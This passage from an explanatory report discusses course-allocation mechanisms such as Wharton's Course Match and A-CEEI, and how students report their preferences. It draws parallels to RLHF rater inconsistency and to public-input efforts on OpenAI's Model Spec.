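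Some of the contradictions may come from errors in the choices. Of the 115 students who received different schedules from the two mechanisms, 17 reversed their choice when they saw the same pair again. These students may have been indifferent, since the questions didn't let them answer that two schedules were equally good. If every answer had an independent 8% chance of being a slip, about 15% of students would reverse their choice, about as many as did. At that rate, slips in the choices would account for about half of the contradictions. This estimate is rough because the other pairs may have been easier or harder to judge.

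Students were much better at ranking courses than at showing how much more they liked one than another. If one schedule contains a student's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th choices and another contains her 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th, her ranking is enough to predict which she'll prefer. It isn't enough if one schedule has her 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th choices and the other has her 3rd to 7th, because her preference depends on how much more she likes her top two than the rest. When a comparison depended on such gaps, the scores were 21 percentage points more likely to contradict the student's choice. Students' preferences also tend to be weaker in these comparisons, but the difference was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler adjusted for that.

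Students left much of the language unused. On average they scored only 12 of the 25 courses, so the computer treated the rest as worthless. More than half made no adjustments for pairs of courses. The few adjustments students made don't seem to have caused extra errors, although the evidence for this is only 87 choices.

The language also couldn't express some things students cared about. Wharton's staff suggested that students like having a class every day from Monday to Thursday and no long gaps between classes. Students were about 6 percentage points more likely to choose the lower-scoring schedule when only that schedule had one of these features. This evidence is weak and comes from few cases, but it fits the Munich students' preference for compact timetables.

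Students with above-average grades contradicted themselves about 4 points less often, though this could be chance. If the difference is real, it matters for fairness, because a student who is better at filling in the form has better prospects than another student with the same budget.

### No stakes and honest instructions

Nothing the students did in the lab affected their real schedules, and the only payment was a draw for two $250 prizes in each session, so some may have taken little care. Carelessness is unlikely to explain why A-CEEI came out ahead, though, because random clicking would make the scores look less accurate and the two mechanisms look more alike. Students who disliked the auction could also have used it badly on purpose, but the invitation didn't mention course allocation, and the second-year students who came had rated the auction almost exactly as their classmates had,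 at 4.69 out of 7 compared with 4.68.

The instructions limit the results more. Students were told to report truthfully and not to think about prices or other people's scores, so the experiment measured how well they could report their preferences when they tried, not whether they would try without being told. Harvard's students, who had no such reason to be honest, strategically misreported their preferences in their draft.

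Budish and Kessler also used surveys to look for problems the theory had missed. Students felt they understood A-CEEI less well than the auction and had less control over the result. But women were less satisfied than men with the auction, and this gap did not appear with A-CEEI. Budish invented the mechanism and later became a director and part-owner of the company that took over Wharton's software in 2017, so it helps that the published results include unfavorable ones.

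Wharton adopted A-CEEI and kept the same language. It added training on expressing strength of preference, which had caused the most trouble, and let students see many more than ten schedules. It also began showing them the prices so they could understand why they had missed a course. School-wide surveys from before and after the switch also favour the new system.

### Correcting scores with questions

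Students find it easier to choose between two schedules than to put numbers on their preferences, so a school could use such choices to correct the numbers. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, designed a system that does this in five steps:

1. The student enters scores and adjustments in Wharton's format.
2. The software trains a small neural network to predict how much she would value any schedule. It guesses that a course she left blank is worth half her lowest score, instead of nothing.
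3. The system calculates provisional prices, which show roughly what she will be able to afford.
4. It asks her to choose between two affordable schedules, retrains her network on the answer and picks the next question. She can stop whenever she likes.
5. The system calculates final prices and allocates the courses as Course Match does, but it uses the networks' predictions in place of the original scores.

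In a simplified example, a student wants two of four courses, which we can call Negotiation, Finance, Marketing and Ethics. She can afford any pair except Negotiation and Finance. She makes a small mistake in every score:

| | Negotiation | Finance | Marketing | Ethics | Best affordable pair | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | Negotiation, Marketing | 135 |
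| Scores she enters | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | Finance, Ethics | 110 |
| After one question | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | Negotiation, Ethics | 125 |
| After two questions | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | Negotiation, Marketing | 135 |

The system first asks her to compare the two pairs of courses that her scores rank highest. She says she prefers Negotiation and Ethics to Finance and Ethics, so the model raises Negotiation's score and lowers Finance's. She then says she prefers Negotiation and Marketing to Negotiation and Ethics, and the model adjusts those scores too. Three of the four scores are still wrong, but the computer now picks the right schedule.

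How much the system learns about a student's preferences depends on which schedules it asks her to compare. It keeps a sorted list of the schedules she has already compared, takes the most promising affordable schedule that isn't on the list, and asks her to compare it with the one in the middle. If she prefers the new schedule, it must also beat everything in the lower half, so the next question needs to cover only the upper half. Sorting ten schedules this way takes at most 25 questions and reveals her preference in all 45 pairs. Comparing each new schedule only with her current favourite reveals less, because when she prefers the favourite, her answer doesn't show how the new schedule compares with the others.

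### Simulated students and their mistakes

Soumalias and colleagues tested the system only on simulated students. In each run, 100 students each wanted up to five of 25 courses. Every student had some favourites among a small set of popular courses, and treated certain related courses as better together or as substitutes. The simulation then added mistakes. Students forgot to score half of the courses, starting with those they liked least, and forgot roughly half of their adjustments. In the version described here, the scores they entered also contained random errors with a standard deviation of 23 points.

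The researchers chose these settings so that the simulated students would resemble the real students in Budish and Kessler's experiment. Both groups scored almost the same number of courses, and the simulated students' scores predicted their choices 81% of the time, compared with 84% for the real students. The results below are percentages of the average value that students would get if Course Match knew their preferences perfectly.

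| | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship, with mistakes | 76.5 | 30.3 |
| Course Match, with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Course Match plus 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Course Match plus 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Course Match, no mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

Asking students ten questions raises the average student's result by about a tenth and the worst-off student's by about a quarter. If the questions are about random schedules instead, the average rises by less than one point. The gains are somewhat smaller when students' favourites overlap more. A student also gains from answering when nobody else does. With ten questions, 79% of students preferred their new schedule to their old one, and 10% preferred the old one.

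In this simulation, the average student loses about 20 points to reporting mistakes and gains less than three when Course Match replaces the dictatorship. A school that compared only the rules would miss the reporting mistakes, which are the larger problem for the average student. The worst-off student gains more from the change of rule, about 11 points, which is almost the same as ten questions add.

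The size of these gains depends on how well the simulation copies real mistakes. It attributes all the contradictions in Budish and Kessler's data to the scores, although some probably came from slips in the choices. It also assumes that students answer the new questions perfectly. Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains remain high when students get many answers wrong, but a later paper from the same group reports that the system loses half its benefit if 16% of answers are wrong. Real students switched sides about 15% of the time on one question, so by the earlier estimate about 8% of their answers were slips. Wharton's language can also express nearly all of the simulated students' preferences, as the 98.8 in the last row shows. As Bissias and colleagues point out, the data from the studies of Course Match have not been released, so other researchers can't easily check how closely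 the simulated students resemble real ones.

A school could test the system directly. Soumalias and colleagues suggest sending every student a survey that compares the schedule she received with the one Course Match would have given her.

### Raters who change their answers

People who rate AI outputs also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. If slips were independent and equally likely on every answer, about one answer in five would be a slip. The sample is tiny, and three days is much longer than the few minutes between the repeated questions at Wharton, but the result suggests that a single comparison can be a poor guide to what someone prefers.

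*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines two larger datasets in which people scored answers on a 100-point scale. In one of them, PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion to report. They judged another 14 to be preferences formed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and later 54 from the same person, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only four cases looked like confusion about the task. These figures cover only people who contradicted themselves, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all raters.

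Non-attitudes are different from the errors that Wharton was trying to fix. A student who enters the wrong score for Negotiation still has a preference about the course, and a better form may help the student report it accurately. But if a rater doesn't care which greeting a chatbot uses, a better form won't help, because she has no preference to report. The developer should let her say that she doesn't care, and should not train a model on her guess.

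Wording can also affect the preferences people report. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the lowest to a reworded version.

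A developer might respond by removing inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, this reverses the majority's judgement on 18.6% of the requests, because the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Careful people may notice more harm, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 also has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of the link. The researchers found that raters' demographics and political views explained very little of their inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't remove mainly one demographic or political group. It would still remove more of the people who think the requests are harmless. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

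Consistency checks also miss a common kind of disagreement, in which raters interpret the question differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass any test that repeats the question, and a developer who pools their answers will be mixing two different measurements. Clearer instructions could fix this, but not the cases in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* in which people understand the question the same way and want different things, as when one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. Asking raters to explain some of their choices would help a developer tell the two situations apart.

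### What a choice leaves out

RLHF already relies on comparisons, which Budish and Kessler found were the easiest questions for students to answer. But Gölz and colleagues showed that comparisons reveal too little about how strongly people feel. Wharton's students had the most trouble putting strength of feeling into numbers, so a developer who switches from comparisons to scores to get this information may get unreliable answers.

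Developers could learn something about the strength of people's preferences by asking them to choose between bundles, without asking for numbers. Suppose a stakeholder ranks four principles for a chatbot in the order privacy, honesty, brevity and humour. A developer could ask whether she would rather have a chatbot that follows her first and last choices or one that follows her second and third. If she picks privacy and humour, and the value she places on each principle doesn't depend on the others, she must prefer privacy to honesty by more than she prefers brevity to humour. As with rankings of schedules, her choice can't show whether she cares more about privacy than someone else does.

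Budish and Kessler also asked students whether they preferred a schedule slightly, clearly or strongly. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could say that one answer was slightly better than the other, much better or about the same. The "slightly better" judgements were less consistent, so the researchers left them out when testing their models. That makes sense for a test that needs clear answers, but doing the same in training could change the outcome. If 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer the other, the model would be trained only on the preferences of the 40.

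### Choosing the next question for a shared model

An AI developer can also let a model decide what to ask next. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adopts such a method from research on RLHF because the two tasks have similar aims. A school wants a schedule the student will love, a developer wants answers users will love, and neither needs to know exactly how people would rank all the bad options.

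The method, double Thompson sampling, starts from a model that estimates the student's preferences and how uncertain those estimates are. The software draws two plausible versions of her preferences at random, finds the best schedule under each, and asks her which schedule is better. The more uncertain the estimates are, the more likely the two versions are to differ on something that matters. In simulations with 300 questions per student, this method raised the value of students' schedules by 19%, compared with 10% for random questions and about 11% for the next best method.

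Targeted questions carry an extra risk when everyone shares one reward model. In course allocation, the questions a student receives change only the model of her own preferences, but in RLHF the choice of pairs can change the result for everybody, as the earlier example with outputs A, B and C showed. A system that asks mostly about answers it already expects people to like may also collect little evidence about what a minority wants. A developer could limit this risk by choosing some questions at random and checking the reward model against people's answers to those questions.

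### When a model answers for someone

The system that Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues designed bases a student's final schedule on a prediction of her preferences, even when the prediction differs from what she reported. She may enter 77 for Finance and receive a schedule based on 72, without ever approving the change. Budish and Kessler note that mechanisms normally use no information about people's preferences beyond what they report, whereas companies such as Amazon and Netflix combine each customer's behaviour with patterns from everyone else's. Patterns from other students could fill in preferences that a student left out, but they could also replace her preferences with those of similar students.

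Soumalias and colleagues offer several replies. Their system trains a separate model for each student, so one student's answers can't affect the estimate of another's preferences. A single model for all students might learn faster, but students could try to influence one another's results, and would do best to wait until others had answered. The questions are also optional, and a student who tries them can still return to her original scores.

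The researchers considered letting the software suggest corrections for students to accept or reject, but decided against it because students would have to review changes to dozens of scores and might make new mistakes. They also tested a version that converts each network back into ordinary scores and adjustments. It produced equally good schedules, although the calculation took about 80 minutes instead of seven. A school could show a student those revised scores and the schedules they rank highest, and ask her only whether to use the revised scores or her own.

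In the 2025 study's method, a student writes a paragraph about what she wants, and a language model answers hundreds of comparisons for her. The paragraph can mention things that Wharton's form has no room for, such as wanting a free day. The models answered 72% to 74% of the questions correctly in the main tests, which was enough to produce the 19% gain. Even 60% would help slightly, but 55% would leave students worse off than with their original scores. However, the students were simulated, other language models wrote their paragraphs from complete lists of their preferences, and every course had unlimited seats. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes in reading a paragraph, but they can't recover a preference that the student forgot to mention. The researchers write that anyone who wants to use the method should first test it as carefully as Wharton tested Course Match.

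Developers who use constitutional AI already let a model make comparisons in people's place, but stakeholders mostly lack the protections that students have. They usually share one reward model, can't see what it has inferred about them and can't go back to their own answers. A developer could restore some of that control by asking stakeholders to answer a random sample of the comparisons a model had made for them, without seeing its choices. If the model disagreed with one group's members much more often than they changed their own answers when asked again, the developer would know that it was not representing that group well.

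## Evidence from universities that changed their mechanism

When Wharton decided to use A-CEEI for everyone, its students had tried it only in a laboratory, where they somewhat preferred it to the points auction. A committee of five professors, nine staff members and four students designed the new system, Course Match, which set its first real schedules in autumn 2013. Wharton surveyed its students before and after the change and kept records of who got which courses. Few of the other mechanisms described so far have evidence of this kind.

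### What the theory left out

Budish and colleagues had to solve three practical problems before a school could use A-CEEI. Students might not be able to report what they wanted, which Wharton's scores and pair adjustments were meant to fix. The other two problems were the size of classrooms and the time needed to find prices.

Budish's theorem allows a course to end up with a few students too many, but a school can't put 42 students in a room with 40 seats. Course Match therefore gives each course two limits, a target and a maximum. For example, a professor might want 36 students in a room that holds 40. Course Match uses 36 as the target when it searches for prices, and the final schedules may go above that but never above 40. A school can also set both limits at 36.

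Students expected their schedules within days. To test one set of prices, a computer has to find the best schedule within each student's budget, for about 1,700 students. A full search involves finding about 4.25 billion such schedules. Even at a thousandth of a second each, that would take one processor about seven weeks. Wharton rented seven servers for 48 hours, and each ran its own searches. The designers had also tried linking servers to work on one search, but the servers then spent so much time communicating that adding more than eight didn't help.

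Students also had to accept the system. The designers wanted to be able to tell every student that she had received the best schedule she could afford, so they rejected some simple solutions that would have made this untrue. For example, the school could have used a lottery to remove students from overfull courses, but some of those students might have wanted the course most. Removing the students who had given the course the lowest scores would have turned the scores into bids, and students would have started to exaggerate them.

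Unlike the food banks' currency, unspent tokens expire at the end of each semester. Wharton's designers thought that letting students save tokens would make their decisions harder and tempt them to misreport their preferences.

### From prices to schedules

The original version of Course Match worked in three stages, which a newer algorithm has since replaced.

The computer searches for prices by starting with random ones and trying about 50 changes at each step. Some changes move every price in proportion to how overfull or underfilled the course is, and others adjust the prices of only one or a few courses. The computer picks the change that leaves the smallest clearing error without repeating an earlier allocation, even if the error is larger than before. After five steps without improvement, it starts again from new random prices.

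In more than 95% of the searches for spring 2014, the computer had to accept worse prices for a while to reach its best solution. Because overfull courses were a more serious problem than empty seats, the designers tried counting each extra student as five times as bad as an empty seat, but they ended up with more overfull courses. They guess that the heavier penalty kept the search away from the worse solutions that lead to better ones.

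To remove extra students, the computer finds the course that is furthest above its maximum and raises its price until at least half of the excess is gone. If 48 students want a course that holds 40, the price rises until no more than 44 want it. The students who drop out buy something else, which may overfill another course, so the computer repeats the step. Prices only go up, so eventually no course is too full. Removing one student at a time took too long, and removing the whole excess at once pushed prices too high.

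**Refilling empty seats.** The higher prices leave empty seats in courses that students still want. If Wharton left these seats for the add-drop period just before classes, they would go to whoever logged in first. Instead, it gives each student 10% more budget, which she can use only to keep her current courses or take open seats. Suppose Chloe has 5,000 tokens and a schedule that costs 4,800. She wants to replace a 500-token course with a 900-token one that has an empty seat. The new schedule would cost 5,200, and her new budget of 5,500 covers it. The computer goes through the students in a fixed order, returning to the top of the list after each change, until nobody wants to switch.

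This last stage fills more seats but makes the allocation somewhat less equal, because students near the top of the list have more open courses to choose from. Second-years go before first-years, as Wharton's students expected. Within each year, students with the smallest lottery bonuses go first, which partly makes up for their bad luck.

The change is small enough to preserve the limit on envy among second-years. The luckiest second-year started with 5,080 tokens and could spend up to 5,588 after the increase, about 12% more than the unluckiest student's original budget. By the earlier calculation, a student could envy another's schedule no matter which single course was removed from it only if that schedule cost at least 14% more than her own budget, even with eight courses each. But a student may now envy someone whose budget was no larger than hers, which A-CEEI itself rules out.

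A-CEEI's proof of honesty in large markets depended on that stricter rule. Budish and colleagues argue that the refilling stage does no harm because it affects almost nobody in a very large market. Wharton isn't that large, and the stage changed the schedules of 222 of its 1,650 students in the first semester. They argue more convincingly for a market of this size that a student would have to predict which courses would have empty seats to gain from lying, and that even then it isn't clear what lie would help her.

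### The first two semesters

Course Match handled 285 courses in autumn 2013 and 344 in spring 2014. Budish and colleagues measure the waste in each allocation by adding up the prices of the empty seats in courses with a positive price and dividing by the value of all seats. Waste was 0.19% in autumn and 0.07% in spring.

On the server with the best solution for spring, the price search left a mismatch of 42 seats. Removing the extra students increased this to 86 seats, all of them empty. The final stage, refilling, reduced it to 13. Administrators then changed some courses at the last minute, so Wharton had to run the search again in less time and used a slightly worse solution.

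These figures show that the computer found good prices, but they don't show that students were better off than under the auction. A random serial dictatorship would also leave no empty seats that anyone wanted, but it would give some students terrible schedules.

To compare fairness, Budish and colleagues looked at how evenly the auction and Course Match spread the most expensive courses. They also calculated Gini coefficients for the total prices of students' schedules. The coefficient is 0 if all schedules cost the same and 1 if one student has everything of value.

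| | Auction, autumn 2012 | Course Match, autumn 2013 | Auction, spring 2013 | Course Match, spring 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-years with no top-20 course | 32% | 13% | 54% | 32% |
| Second-years with no top-40 course | 14% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Second-years with three or more top-40 courses | 20% | 2% | 9% | 0% |
| Gini coefficient, second-years | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Gini coefficient, first-years | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

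Wharton's annual survey also asked students for their opinions, and the table shows the percentage who answered 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 2014 column covers the first year of Course Match, and the earlier columns cover the auction.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registration system is effective | 43% | 43% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| I was satisfied with my schedule | – | – | – | 45% | 64% |
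| The system allocates classes fairly | – | – | – | 28% | 65% |

### How much credit Course Match deserves

Wharton switched all its students at the same time, so there was no control group to show what another year of the auction would have produced. The students and the course list also differed between the two years. First-years who answered the 2014 survey had never used the auction, so they couldn't compare the two mechanisms.

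Only the question about effectiveness was asked in earlier years, and its results are a reason for some caution. Ratings of the auction's effectiveness fell by 19 points between 2011 and 2013, so Wharton compared Course Match with the auction's worst year. The 2014 rating was 29 points higher than in 2013 but only 10 points higher than in 2011. Satisfaction with schedules rose by 19 points under Course Match. If it had fallen by the same amount between 2011 and 2013, students in 2011 might have been as satisfied with their schedules as they were under Course Match. Nobody can check this, because Wharton added the question about schedules only in the auction's last year.

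The rating for fairness rose by 37 points, about twice as much as the rating for effectiveness had fallen. Even if students had been fed up with the auction in 2013, a return to their earlier mood probably wouldn't explain a change this large. This is the best evidence in the surveys that Course Match improved something students cared about. It would be stronger if Budish and colleagues had reported how many students answered.

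The Gini coefficients are less informative than they look. Under Course Match, a student's schedule can't cost more than 110% of her budget, and everyone in the second year has nearly the same budget, so no one can hold a schedule worth several times another student's budget. The auction had no such limit. According to MetroMBA, a news site about business schools, students bought seats at low prices in the first round and sold them as prices rose, and a few accumulated a very large number of points. A lower coefficient confirms that Course Match ended this, but it is weak evidence of whether students liked their schedules, because a student who loves unpopular courses may be delighted with a schedule that costs nothing.

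The prices also mean different things in the two systems. Students in the auction bid according to what they expected others to bid, while Course Match calculated prices from reported preferences. The 20 most expensive courses in the auction may therefore not have been the 20 that students wanted most.

The figures for those courses are still useful, especially for autumn. Second-years averaged about one top-20 seat each in autumn of both years, so Course Match spread roughly the same number of seats among more people. In spring their average rose from about 0.54 to 0.73, so some of that semester's improvement came from second-years holding more of these seats, possibly at the expense of first-years.

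Several people who reported these results had a stake in them. Cachon had chaired the committee that designed Course Match, and the paper disclosed that Othman and a research laboratory overseen by Budish might receive royalties if anyone sold the software. Cognomos, which now sells Course Match, lists Othman as a founder. Its directors include Budish and Alec Lamon, a head of IT at Wharton who also served on the committee. The school's administrators had no right to review the paper before publication. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but an independent evaluation would be more persuasive.

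### Later use at Wharton and elsewhere

Wharton was still using Course Match for autumn 2026, 13 years after the first run, but it has changed how students adjust their schedules afterwards. In the original design, students could add and drop courses first-come, first-served once they had their schedules. Now they first submit requests during a two-day "buffer period", and Wharton processes them together at the end. First-come, first-served changes begin only after that. Wharton evidently still saw a reason to limit the advantage of logging in early.

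Long use shows that a system works well enough to keep, but a school may also keep it because replacing it would be expensive. Cachon said early on that students' response had been "overwhelmingly positive", as Clear Admit reported, but he was not a neutral judge. Public complaints are hard to find, but that isn't strong evidence of satisfaction, because unhappy students may complain to the school or to one another. Wharton could probably provide better evidence, because it still runs a stakeholder survey. If the survey has kept the old questions, the school has 12 more years of ratings, enough to tell whether the jump in 2014 lasted.

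The Rotman School of Management in Toronto and UCLA's Anderson School of Management have also replaced bidding with Course Match. Rotman switched in about 2017. In a conference session titled *Would You let an Algorithm Assign Student Schedules?*, Woods (2019), a member of Rotman, said that its auction had frustrated students and sometimes left them with incomplete schedules. Woods called Course Match a "huge success" that removed most of the manual work and gave students schedules they liked, but the session description includes no figures.

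Rotman could now see the real demand for each course and identify sections it didn't need, which no auction had let it do, because students reported what they wanted and not just what they thought they could win. Budish and colleagues give the example of two courses that look equally popular in enrolment figures because both are full with 60 students. If seats were unlimited, 200 students might take one and only 20 the other.

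Some schools have changed how students report their preferences. Columbia Business School students sort classes into four groups (Favorite, Great, Good and Acceptable) instead of scoring them from 0 to 100, according to the school's *MBA Course Match Course Selection Guide*. Only one class can be the Favorite. Students can also order the classes within each group and set rules, such as taking only one class from a list. The University of Toronto's psychology department uses an even simpler format, in which students just rank the classes they want, according to the university's *A Guide to Using Course Match*.

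With simpler formats, students don't have to express how much more they like one course than another, which Wharton's students found the hardest task. But the software still has to determine whether a student would rather have one Great class and one Acceptable class or two Good ones. If she can't report that preference, the designers have to choose a rule for her. Good results with Wharton's form therefore don't automatically apply to Columbia's, even though both schools call their system Course Match.

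The schools that switched could provide much better evidence than they have so far. They switched in different years, so researchers could compare how ratings changed at each school after it switched with how they changed over the same years at schools that hadn't switched yet. This would help separate the effect of Course Match from general changes in students' mood. Researchers would also need to include any school that tried Course Match and dropped it, since schools are more likely to give talks about their successes.

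At Munich, more than a third of the students who answered the survey still preferred the old system, so a fairer mechanism won't necessarily win over almost everyone. That survey was small, and Munich and Wharton asked different questions. Still, Wharton's new mechanism replaced an auction that only 28% of its students rated highly for fairness, so a school with a more popular system would probably gain less from switching.

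Nearly all this evidence comes from schools of modest size. Budish and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a university like Ohio State, with about 60,000 students, would need roughly 20 times as much computing time as Wharton. They considered this feasible, partly because students there would probably still report preferences for only 15 to 30 courses each. The estimate assumes that finding prices is no harder with thousands of courses, which Budish and colleagues couldn't confirm.

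### Public input into AI models

AI developers have also asked groups of people to help shape a shared set of rules. In an early example, the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers turned the results into a list and trained an experimental model on it. They then used standard tests and hired raters to compare this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

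OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), released in February, drew on pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, describes a more detailed exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

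The participants didn't read the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people were likely to disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

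The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec can be read in different ways, and that the model doing the ranking had learned from human preferences during its earlier training. It might therefore agree with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. The figure also depends on which answers people saw, because someone choosing among four similar answers can't show that she wanted something quite different. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences vary much more than the answers models usually give. OpenAI deliberately wrote three of the four answers to represent different opinions, which should have made disagreements easier to find.

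OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved its agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but couldn't have read the responses of a much larger group.

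OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI says it adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. The staff considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would make large-scale manipulation easier.

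A developer has good reason to keep that power, since harmful behaviour shouldn't become acceptable just because a sample of users likes it. But keeping it makes the effect of public input hard to measure. At Wharton, a student's scores directly determine which of the affordable schedules she gets. At OpenAI, a model interprets a participant's ranking, and the result must be written up as a proposal and pass an internal review before it can change anything. If a proposal fails, she may not know whether other participants disagreed, the model misinterpreted her ranking or the reviewers rejected it.

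OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) makes this more than a technical problem, because it includes the principle that "Humanity should be in control" of how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. But according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group of its staff approves the final version. Wharton's administrators also kept the final say, but four students served on the committee that designed the system.

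### Asking participants about the result

OpenAI did not ask the participants in its August 2025 study whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. It lists this as a limitation and says that finding out would require going back to people and asking about both the proposed rule and its effects on the model.

A follow-up study did go back to many of them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used criteria that participants in the original study had rated for each prompt, on a scale from −10 to 10. For example, an answer about universal basic income might get credit for citing real trials of the policy. Participants could also write their own criteria. After the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant ones, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

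They combined the criteria in two ways. The full version keeps them all, even when they conflict, and weights each one by

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4).

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets a weight of 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Only the person who wrote a new criterion could rate it, so one person who wrote a criterion and gave it a 10 would have as much influence as those 16 people. The researchers chose this formula so that additional raters would add some weight, but they don't claim it is the best one.

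The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. It is easier to use but can remove minority views. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include relevant Islamic context, and neither made the final four. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects the biases of the group's dominant perspectives.

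In the follow-up, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked answers to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, they saw the answer that had originally ranked highest and two versions rewritten by a model, one using the criteria and the other aiming only to be more helpful and clear. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, both among people who had worked on the criteria and among those who hadn't, so the scores captured something that wasn't specific to the original group.

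The scores predicted the whole group's ranking better, matching its order for about 75% of pairs. But most people use a model on their own and may not share the average opinion. Even a score that correctly identifies the group's favourite answer can be wrong about what a large minority prefers.

The follow-up tested whether the criteria could predict which answers people would prefer. It didn't test whether the changes to the Spec had improved OpenAI's models, because participants saw rewritten answers and not the behaviour of models before and after those changes. A model's behaviour can easily differ from the rewritten answers. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text and partly because models sometimes generalize in unexpected ways. In Wharton's survey, by contrast, students rated the system that had set their schedules.

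A developer could ask participants the same kind of question and get a clearer answer than Wharton did. Wharton couldn't easily run both mechanisms at once, because all the students were competing for the same seats. A developer could run the old and new models at the same time, randomly assign each participant to one of them for a few weeks without saying which, then ask how satisfied they were and whether the model's rules seemed fair. The people who used the old model would be the control group that Wharton lacked. The developer should also include people who took no part in the original exercise, because participants may prefer the new model just because they hope it reflects their advice.

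## Auditing the rule and its results

A satisfaction survey can show whether students like their schedules, but not whether they could have got better ones by lying. The proof that students can't gain by lying under A-CEEI applies only to groups of students far larger than any real school's, so a school has to test its own allocation. It could change one student's report, run the allocation again and see whether she gets a better schedule. For years this was impractical because each run took so long. Budish's early computer tests covered only two students and four courses.

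In 2023, Budish and colleagues introduced an algorithm fast enough to search for ways students could gain by misreporting their preferences, and they ran this search at three real schools.

### A faster way to find prices

Unlike Course Match's original search, the new algorithm always changes all the prices together, and it also makes small changes to students' budgets. Its basic version has four steps:

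1. Set every price to zero.
2. Work out which schedules each student would buy if her budget were slightly larger or smaller.
3. Choose the budget changes that leave the smallest mismatch between the seats students want and the seats available.
4. If the mismatch is zero, stop. Otherwise, raise the prices of overfull courses, lower the prices of underfilled ones, and go back to step 2.

Suppose 41 students want a course with 40 seats. Raising the price might make four of them drop it. But if Chloe has 5,092 tokens and her schedule costs 5,090, the computer can take three tokens from her instead, so only she has to switch. In the tests, students' initial budgets differed by up to about 2%, and the computer could then move each budget up or down by about 1%.

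Changing prices one at a time had proved useful in tests of the earlier search, but those tests used invented preferences and counted steps instead of hours. With real preferences, changing all the prices together worked better, even though the mismatch between seats and students sometimes grew for a while. The budget changes helped most. Searches without them still had average clearing errors above 30 by the time the basic version had matched seats and students exactly.

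In one comparison, the full version of the new algorithm found perfect prices in less than a minute, while the old one had not found any after four hours. The researchers' largest problems, with several thousand students, took less than an hour on a laptop. Nothing guarantees that perfect prices exist, but the algorithm has found them in every case so far. A school can therefore skip the later stages of Course Match, which removed students from overfull courses and refilled empty seats.

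Schedules were also worth more on average, by the students' own scores, in 10 of the 12 school terms compared. The differences ranged from a loss of 1% to a gain of 11%. This comparison left out the old system's refilling stage, which might have narrowed the gap.

But the budget changes undermined the argument that Chloe should report honestly. That argument assumed her report doesn't affect her budget, and now it can, because the computer reads everyone's reports before adjusting the budgets. The researchers therefore ranked students by their initial budgets and added a rule that no student may envy anyone ranked below her. The original A-CEEI meets this condition automatically, and the proof about large markets relies on it.

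### Searching for profitable lies

Cognomos supplied the researchers with students' reports from three business schools. One had about 150 students and the others about 500 each, and all three offered about 50 classes. The researchers treated these reports as honest and tested each student in four steps:

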